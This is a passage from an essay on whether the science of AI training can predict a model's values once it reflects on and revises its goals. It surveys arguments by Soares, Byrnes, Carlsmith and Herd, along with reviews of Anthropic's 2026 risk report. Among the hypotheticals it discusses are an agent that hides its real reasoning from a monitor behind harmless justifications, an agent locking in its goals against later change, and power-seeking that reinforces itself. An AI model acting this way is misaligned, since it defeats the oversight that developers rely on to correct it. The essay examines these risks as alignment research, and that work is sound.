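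The essay answers with compatibilism, the view that an agent can be free even though its choices have causes. Values can be an agent's own if they fit together, survive the agent's reflection and shape its behavior in ways it would want. Their source doesn't matter, because nothing can control its own origin, as the philosopher Galen Strawson argued. People didn't choose their genes or upbringing either. Claude replied that the argument helped.

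This is a good answer to the claim that reflection must undermine trained values. A mother who reads an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't usually love her children less. Similarly, the hospital assistant could learn exactly which examples taught it to respect consent, and could still respect consent without making any mistake in its reasoning.

However, compatibilism doesn't show that the assistant will do so. The argument concerns whether a value belongs to an agent, and a value can belong to an agent without being good or lasting. Claude's agreement adds little independent support, because training also shaped which arguments Claude accepts. The essay includes the hope that future models will train on the exchange and remember it. If they do, it will be a small example of training data influencing how a model reflects.

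### A designer who is still surprised

The usual response is that a fully determined process can still be unpredictable. A hash function, for instance, turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Its rules are public and involve no chance, but changing one letter of the text gives an unrelated string, and in practice the only way to find the new string is to run the function. If reflection is like this, knowing that trained circuitry carries it out won't help anyone predict the result.

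Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, illustrates the problem with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. He prefers this to the usual comparison between evolution and AI training because Ev, like a programmer, designs on purpose. She wants people to spread their genes, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She adjusts the design based on how test groups in Africa behave, then leaves people alone until 2025.

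Ev knows every drive she put into people, but their behavior still surprises her. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. The taste for sweetness she gave them worked well on the foods of the time, and it has since led to ice cream and Coca-Cola. She made exploring pleasurable to get people out into their surroundings, but they now sit indoors exploring imaginary worlds in video games.

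People have also begun to alter the design itself. They take Ozempic because they dislike their appetite, Adderall because they dislike how their attention works, and hormonal contraceptives because they don't want sex to lead to children. These are the closest human parallels to self-modification. In each case, a person acts on some of the values Ev's design produced and overrides others, so Ev would have needed to predict which values the person would act on.

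The counterpoint is that people still have these drives. Byrnes credits Kaj Sotala with the observation that people still like sweet things, food when they're hungry, and sex. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace go further and argue that Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants may settle other planets. Byrnes replies that this depends on what Ev wanted. If people replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, she might be delighted or horrified, and either reaction would be consistent with her original design.

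Commenters on Soares's post had a similar argument about children. One pointed out that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. At a hypothetical rate of 1.5 births per woman, compared with a replacement rate of about 2.1, each generation would be 71% as large as the last, and the tenth would be about 3% of the original size. The other side replied that hardly anyone in rich countries gives up having children for the sake of education. On that view, the human case offers little support for the prediction that an AI trained to care about people would end up not caring about them at all.

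Byrnes's own examples suggest that Ev, if she expected her creations to invent things, could have forecast stronger stimulation of the drives she gave them, though not which inventions would provide it. Ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl all act on innate drives more directly than what came before. Byrnes says this pattern describes what happens to a culture over time, while individuals often don't want the strongest stimulus available. He has no wish to take cocaine, for example. He also thinks no technology yet exploits the social instincts behind people's most cherished values very effectively, though AI companions may change that.

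Two objections to the story concern Ev herself. The first is that a better designer might have foreseen many of her surprises, since they seem predictable. Byrnes hopes so, but points out that this is easier to say in hindsight, especially about a system that keeps inventing new options. The second is that Ev didn't supervise anyone. She had no tools for reading minds and spent 100,000 years on Mount Olympus, while AI developers can test a system beforehand and monitor it afterward. Byrnes thinks supervision would make a big difference if people could keep it up. He has less faith in testing, because he is still "radically uncertain" about humanity's future even though he has seen a great deal of human behavior and can examine his own mind.

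The story is good evidence that a list of drives isn't enough for a forecast, but weaker evidence that no science could provide one. Ev never studied how people reflect, and she had only one human history to learn from. Her forecast also had to cover about 5,000 generations, while an AI developer might need one that covers only the next few months.

### Damping and amplification

A simple calculation seems to support the pessimists. Suppose that a science of training can predict each step of a system's reflection with 99% reliability. If the errors are independent and nothing ever corrects them, the chance of predicting 200 steps correctly is

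0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. To get a 90% chance, the science would have to predict each step with about 99.95% reliability.

This calculation treats every wrong prediction as fatal, but a system that takes an unexpected step may still reach the expected conclusion. The assistant might think first about sedatives when a forecaster expected bed rails, and decide in both cases to ask the patient. A better model would follow the distance between the predicted values and the actual ones:

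d(t+1) = a · d(t) + e

Here d(t) is the distance after t steps, e is the new error that each step adds, and a is the factor by which each step multiplies the existing distance. Reflection damps differences if a is below 1 and amplifies them if a is above 1. The table shows the results over 50 steps.

| Factor a | What becomes of an initial deviation of 1 | Total if each step adds an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
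| 0.9 | 0.005 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 1,164 |

With a factor of 0.9, the total error can never exceed ten times the error of a single step, however long the system reflects. With a factor of 1.1, a deviation too small to measure can eventually dominate the result, and reducing the initial error to a tenth of its size would extend an equally good forecast by only 24 steps. The factors are invented, but they show that the dispute depends more on whether reflection damps or amplifies small differences than on how precisely we can measure a system's initial values.

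Damping alone doesn't guarantee that a system's starting goals persist, because it could bring every system to the same end point, as with Goertzel's metagoals. But training also shapes how a system revises its goals, so the end point could still be predictable from training even if the starting goals barely affected it.

Several mechanisms would probably damp a system's drift. The AI in Turner's story watches for drift and restores earlier versions of itself, and if an assistant regularly asked the hospital's managers for advice, they would correct its mistakes. Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that training a model to act a certain way in some situation mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. A system that trains on its own conclusions should therefore usually stay close to where it was.

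Pope's own worry about feedback loops still stands, and some processes clearly amplify themselves. Elsewhere in *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare drug addiction to a spiral of self-modifications in which each step makes the next more likely. Something similar could happen in Turner's story if each successful use of power strengthened the power-seeking shard.

If reflection has many coherent end points, a system close to one of them will tend to return to it after a disturbance, but the same system could go either way if it were halfway between two. Two rules for "harmless" fitted the hospital assistant's training equally well, so it may begin about halfway between them, where a single case could decide which rule it settles on. An assistant whose training had included many conflicts over consent might begin much closer to one rule, and the order of the cases would matter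 less.

Reflection can also amplify a forecast's errors about some features of a system while shrinking its errors about others. Suppose a forecast begins with an error of 0.01 about the assistant's taste in ward layouts and an equal error about its aversion to deceiving patients. If each step of reflection multiplies the first error by 1.1 and the second by 0.9, then after 50 steps the first will be 1.17 and the second about 0.00005. The forecast would no longer be reliable about ward layouts, but it would still be accurate about deception. Researchers haven't measured these factors for any system's long reflection on its values, so neither side can yet cite this arithmetic as support.

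### Strange values that work well enough

In a 2025 essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, Joe Carlsmith gives a reason for hope even if reflection leaves a system's values somewhat strange. His comparison with image classifiers is part of a larger argument about which kinds of value can tolerate error.

Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty," an alien concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. The first AI is safe partly because it won't lie even when lying would give it more power. Carlsmith argues that the second could be safe too, because the two concepts may also agree in the unfamiliar cases that matter. People's ideas of honesty also differ slightly, but if Bob and Sally agree about every ordinary case and you trust Sally in an unusual one, those differences alone aren't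 a reason to expect Bob to lie.

This tolerance depends on how a system uses the concept. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is good enough for recognizing cats in photographs, but could give a bizarre result if a system searched for the most catlike image possible. A rule against lying works more like recognition. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action. Carlsmith accepts the argument about extreme pursuit of slightly wrong goals, but he hasn't seen a comparable argument that an AI with a slightly wrong version of obedience would turn to dangerous power-seeking.

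A reflective AI might still remove such rules because they make its behavior inconsistent over time. A rule against lying, for example, might make it refuse to tell one lie today even though refusing will lead it to tell five later. Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will come to act as if they maximize a consistent utility function, because otherwise they can lose resources by going round in circles, like Omohundro's traveler. Carlsmith doubts that this puts much pressure on a real agent. Its preferences can be consistent at each moment even if they change over time, and the losses may be small. People who want to succeed usually gain more from exercise or a public-speaking class than from removing every inconsistency in their preferences.

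He takes more seriously the danger that an AI working hard toward a distant goal will look for gaps in its rules. He thinks making the rules absolute isn't a good solution, because an AI terrified of breaking them would be useless. The rules could also stop constraining the AI if it came to understand the world in new terms. Its concept of lying might no longer apply clearly, much as a definition based on Newton's physics might fail for someone who thinks in terms of quantum mechanics.

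Carlsmith also thinks pessimists weigh the evidence unevenly. If they treat the erratic behavior of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, they should treat the good behavior of other models in new situations as a sign that it is easier. When he wrote, AI systems that misbehaved seemed mostly to be pursuing goals that people could understand, such as finishing a task. He hadn't seen a convincing case of one going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own, though he warned that this could change fast.

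Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, another supplement to their book. They see the odd cases as evidence that the systems are pursuing something other than what their developers intended. They argue that today's systems may seldom meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent one would meet them constantly, because its intelligence would give it options nobody has ever had. They compare this to modern food, nearly all of which would have been extreme by our ancestors' standards.

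Carlsmith replies that the change needn't be so great. Developers could increase a system's intelligence only while it had no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with anything dangerous. The dangerous situations would still differ from the tests, but perhaps not by much.

Carlsmith's plan is persuasive for a system that gets its abilities from training runs, because developers can decide when to stop and test. It fits less well with premise 1, because a system that keeps learning from its own work after the tests doesn't stay at the level they measured. Reflection can also change how a system uses a concept. An AI may start by using schmonesty to rule out some actions, then ask what schmonesty is for and decide to promote it everywhere, as Herd imagined an AI setting out to spread the truth. Small differences between schmonesty and honesty would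 then matter much more. Carlsmith's case is therefore strongest for systems of intermediate ability. He makes it mainly for them, and hopes they will help people find a safer way to build the next ones.

### What the reply does to the three conclusions

For any system that still runs on its trained weights, the reply refutes the boldest conclusion, taken literally, that training doesn't determine behavior. A more defensible version is that later events affect a system's final goals more than differences in training do. This is true only if reflection amplifies small differences in experience. Models that rewrote their own prompts mostly resembled themselves more than one another, which is evidence against this version, but only for short experiments with fixed weights.

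The reply is much weaker against the moderate conclusion, that nobody can predict the behavior from training. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that an AI's present makeup guides its self-modification, so showing that training built the circuitry doesn't answer them. A forecaster would have to show that errors in predicting a given feature shrink as the AI reflects. This seems easier to show for an aversion to lying than for a complete set of final goals, just as Ev could have predicted that people would go on liking sweet food but not that they would invent Ozempic.

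The mildest conclusion is that predicting reflective systems belongs to another science, such as agent foundations. That science can explain why an agent with settled goals would protect them. It can't predict which conflicts a particular network will detect, or whether the network's respect for consent affects its planning, because those depend on what the network learned. Researchers would therefore need both that science and the study of training to predict the same stage of the process.

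Premise 5 is therefore too strong. Gradient descent directly produces the dispositions that begin a system's reflection, so a science of training can study them. The reply doesn't refute the weaker premise that this science can't yet follow those dispositions through thousands of steps, most of them in situations the system's own earlier steps created. But that premise describes the present state of the science and could stop being true.

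## What the argument would mean for research on training

Suppose the argument is partly right, and research on training can describe a system as it begins to reflect but not over the months that follow. Researchers would then have to decide whether to move to another subject, use their findings while they still apply, or study reflection as well.

### Theories that would outlast the change

In his second 2022 post, Soares reviewed about a dozen research programs. He asked whether each one, if it succeeded on its own terms, would let people direct a system toward a goal of their choice after a sharp left turn. He concluded that most would not, and that far more people should work on programs that might.

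His minimum standard is a system that reliably goes on making diamonds. He thinks nobody knows how to build such a system, even though a diamond is only carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Building a truthful AI is harder, because the meaning of "truthful" depends on what is in the operators' minds and on which phrasings would manipulate them.

The program closest to deep learning science is one Soares attributes, perhaps unfairly, to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. It is based on the observation that in current systems, values are hard to separate from abilities and from how developers trained them. Under this program, researchers would look for a training method that produces systems both capable and aligned, then publish it for everyone to use. Soares replies that this plan assumes a solution to the hard problem and adds two more steps, because the method would have to guarantee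 alignment through the sharp left turn and then become popular. He also doubts that values and abilities will stay linked after the turn just because they are linked now.

This objection is strong when developers have only seen a method work on weaker models. It is weaker if they know why the method works, because they could then say under what conditions it should stop working. The purpose of a science of training is to provide that explanation.

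Soares is more favorable to interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, but he thinks it would solve the problem only if three conditions were met. The tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts in a system that had been through the turn. The system's design would have to make it unusually easy to aim the system at a chosen concept. And the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding of the system to aim it. He is skeptical of all three. He still wants more of this research, mainly to support some other plan, though he worries that developers will first use it to make systems more capable.

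To show how the tools could fail, he imagines someone who scans mammals' brains throughout evolution and learns to decode vision and hunger. The method keeps working up to the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools can't decode its thoughts about topology.

A reader objected that neuroscientists learn a lot about human brains from animals. Rob Bensinger, who helped write the post, answered that Soares would probably not call a perfect understanding of an earlier system useless. But researchers were nowhere near such an understanding, he said, and once the new kind of system existed, they would have little time to study it before the technology spread. On his account, some findings about earlier systems may carry over, but researchers may not have time to work out which ones do.

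John Wentworth, who is associated with a research program called "natural abstractions," suspects that concepts have a common format that depends more on the structure of the world than on the mind using them. If so, people who understood the format could find the concept of a diamond in an AI even after it had revised its whole picture of physics. Soares says this would directly solve a big part of the problem, but he doesn't believe the key hypothesis. He thinks interpretability is very unlikely to succeed well enough to aim one of the first very capable systems, and that natural abstractions is slightly less likely to work out.

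If the natural abstractions hypothesis is true, networks with different architectures and data should form many of the same concepts. Deep learning researchers are well equipped to check whether they do, so researchers interested in natural abstractions would still have reason to study trained networks.

The purer alternative is the theory of agents, which Soares associates with Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and a few others. He expected that, at the pace of the previous decade, this work would take about a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He thought that early breakthroughs, or fifty researchers instead of three to six, might shorten that. The case for moving people out of the study of training therefore depends on agent theory speeding up. Somebody would still have to find out which goals a particular network starts with.

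Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on truthful AI Soares had criticized, said he was not working directly on the central problem because he did not see it clearly enough and feared doing work that he would later think had missed the point. He preferred to build up related knowledge and return to the problem now and then, which he compared to the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's image of a rising sea that slowly opens a shell. Researchers could defend the study of training in the same way, provided they keep returning to the central problem.

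### Help from systems that have not yet changed

Even if findings about training eventually stop applying to AI systems, they still apply during the earlier period when those systems may be able to help with alignment research. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd hopes that training and safeguards could delay an agent's discovery that its goals are uncertain for long enough that it could help people find a more durable solution. Carlsmith hopes for similar help from systems of intermediate ability.

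One safeguard is to check an agent's plans before it acts. A fresh copy of the model could compare each proposed action or memory change with a written constitution, and look for new beliefs that would alter the agent's alignment. Less important decisions would get less checking, to keep the cost down. Developers already have commercial reasons to build something like this, since agents that stray from their tasks waste money and embarrass the companies that made them.

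Herd thinks that monitoring an agent's reasoning may postpone dangerous reasoning but probably won't prevent it indefinitely. A sufficiently intelligent agent would realize it was being monitored, and might write down harmless justifications while doing its real thinking elsewhere. Postponement may be enough for someone who wants the agent's help only for a while.

The agent might also make its own goals more stable. Herd compares a current model's goals to a liquid that takes the shape of whatever the user asks. An agent with several open-ended goals may realize they compete for its time and that a later version of itself could drop some of them. It would then have a reason to rank them and protect the ranking, and the liquid would become a solid. Herd once hoped this would happen while the goals were still the ones people had given it. He now thinks an agent about to fix its goals would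 first want to be sure what they were, which would start the inquiry he fears. Developers might avoid this by training an agent mainly to follow instructions, then instructing it to work out how to keep its alignment from changing. He doesn't know whether that is viable.

The period of help could also be very short. Soares argues that decoding an alien mind takes a lot of ability, and that the first systems with that kind of ability will quite plausibly have already been through the turn. If he was also right in his argument with Karnofsky, an AI becomes useful for alignment research just as its goals become unreliable.

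This is less of a problem for work with a clear measure of success. Claude agents did well in the experiment on supervising stronger models, where people had chosen both the problem and the scoring. Deciding which problems matter is harder to hand over to AI. People who rely on AI help might therefore do best to turn as much alignment research as they can into well-specified tasks. A better science of training would help them choose those tasks.

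### Making reflection part of the science

If reflection runs on trained circuitry, researchers can try to train and measure it. Herd points out that "misgeneralization" is an odd name for what goes wrong when a system applies its goals in a new setting. The network usually generalizes correctly from the examples it had, and the mistake is in which examples the developer chose. A developer who never includes reflection in training leaves its outcome to inductive bias.

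Developers could prompt a model during training to reason about its top-level goals in as many ways as they can think of, and discourage the reasoning that leads to bad conclusions. They would have to be extremely thorough, because an agent with even a little lasting memory might need to reach a bad conclusion only once for it to persist. Testing can't easily show that they have been thorough enough. A developer who saw no failures in 3,000 independent tests could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000. At a rate just under that, agents doing a million similar tasks would fail nearly a thousand times.

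Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, whose replies Soares printed in his post, were working on a different kind of training, meant to make a system update its goals properly whenever its model of the world changed. In their test, an image classifier learned from faces whose expressions always matched a word written on them. It then received unlabeled images in which the expression and the word conflicted, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The classifier was supposed to detect that either feature could explain its earlier labels, keep both possibilities open and ask a person which one mattered.

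The hospital assistant's two rules for "harmless" have the same structure. An assistant that had learned this habit would notice that the rules conflict and ask the managers before settling on either. Soares considered the habit a worthwhile precaution but a shallow one, since people must first get a system to care about the concept they are trying to clarify. He is right that asking is not enough by itself, but if an early accident can decide which of two rules a system keeps, a habit of pausing to ask at that moment could matter more than he thought.

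Researchers could also help a model understand and endorse the values it already has, as the essay on self-creation tried to do for Claude. Later reasoning training could undo the effect of such material, as it often did in OpenAI's study of documents about misaligned AI. A model can also easily say that it endorses its values, so researchers would need to check whether the endorsement changed what the model did after reflecting.

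#### Herd's experiments

Herd proposes a series of experiments in which researchers would get a model to reason about its goals at length, then measure changes in what it said about them and how it behaved. They would vary the model, the length of the conversation, the task and the amount of randomness in the model's answers. The first experiments would only test whether any current model, under any conditions, says it has changed its goals after thinking about them.

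Current models may not reason about themselves deeply enough for this to happen unprompted. Herd therefore suggests having a second model interrupt with Socratic questions, ethical paradoxes or hostile arguments, to imitate the reasoning of a more capable system and bring out the worst case. But this would partly measure how easily one model can persuade another. One control group could face equally persistent questions about an unrelated subject, and another could reflect for just as long without interruption.

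To inform deep learning science, the experiments would also need to vary the training. Herd's design compares models and prompts, which could show that reflection changes goals but not which part of training was responsible. Researchers could start several copies of one model, give each a known set of extra examples about consent or honesty, and then put them all through the same long reflection. Hao and Ho ran a similar small-scale experiment on the meaning of "I," but without the long reflection.

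Herd tried a rough version by hand with Claude Opus 4.1. He ran only one session, to avoid picking the best of several, and told the model that the scenario was hypothetical because he distrusts studies that claim to have fooled a model. Claude produced many of his arguments without his help but needed a lot of prodding to reason in depth. It also suggested, more or less spontaneously, preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. One session full of leading questions can't show how often a model would do this.

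Herd also cites a larger set of observations from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4. In automated tests that gave the models set tasks or roles, about 13% of interactions entered what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns. Anthropic had seen no other state like it. The models were not reasoning specifically about their goals, so the finding bears only indirectly on premise 3. But it suggests that separate long conversations can end up in the same unusual state. Researchers could measure such a pattern across versions of a model, even though nobody seems to have predicted this one from the training.

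### Whether evidence could arrive in time

Researchers will find it hard to choose among these courses if nothing they observe before the change can show who is right. Soares anticipated the charge that his view can't be refuted, and replied that he was naming in advance some things he wouldn't count against it, so that nobody could later demand that he change his mind. These include good answers to moral questions and better scores on other measures of alignment before the change. By analogy, he says, chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this is no reason to expect that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes.

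He thought he might change his mind given a technical understanding of intelligence, or if a system passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He could not specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognize them. Full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to affect what anyone worked on. He admitted it was inconvenient that people already have most of the early evidence he expects, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late.

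A claim can be true and still be hard to test in time, but Soares can't expect other people to share his confidence in a claim like that. He is also slightly too strict in refusing to count good behavior, which is weak evidence against his view. Suppose an optimist gives a new model a 95% chance of doing well on its alignment tests, and Soares gives it 90%. Each success then multiplies the odds in the optimist's favor by about 1.06, and ten independent successes would raise an undecided observer's confidence in the optimist's view from 50% to 63%. Ten models trained in much the same way would tend to succeed or fail together, so the real shift would be smaller.

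A bigger problem is that nobody specified the thresholds beforehand, so later events can't settle the matter. Since he wrote, AI systems have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which looks like mastery of a field well beyond the examples in their training. An optimist could say that they passed a threshold without a turn. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their reinforcement learning after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. A pessimist could say that those incidents were the beginning of a turn.

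Developers' assurances have the same defect. Cotra writes that companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

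Smaller claims within the dispute are easier to test. Researchers can check whether the order in which a model considers cases changes its conclusions, and whether a value that plays no part in planning disappears sooner than one that does. If both sides wrote down their predictions in advance, the results could change their minds before a superintelligence exists. Negative results in current models would not rule out a change at some higher level of ability, but the pessimists would then have to say what they expect to change.

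### A low risk that depends on limited ability

A review from October 2026 shows that little of today's assurance comes from knowledge of training. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report covering its models up to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low."

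Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, as part of its case, that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. It supports this with four claims. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" given the company's experience with earlier models and its direct tests of the current ones, but only "somewhat unlikely" given deliberately adversarial training experiments and the way the models were actually trained. The argument from training is therefore one of the weaker parts of the case.

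METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

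The review didn't find that the models were misaligned, so it doesn't support Soares's prediction that alignment will fail. But it does mean that the main reason not to worry will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models are scaled up.

That improvement may already be well under way. METR had much fuller access to company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development. According to the blog post on the risk report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability no longer distinguish between strong models.

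Developers could eventually argue that a model is safe because of what they know about its training, rather than because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. To argue this for a model that has that ability, they would need evidence of which dispositions training had produced, and evidence from long experiments that those dispositions survive when the model reflects on them.
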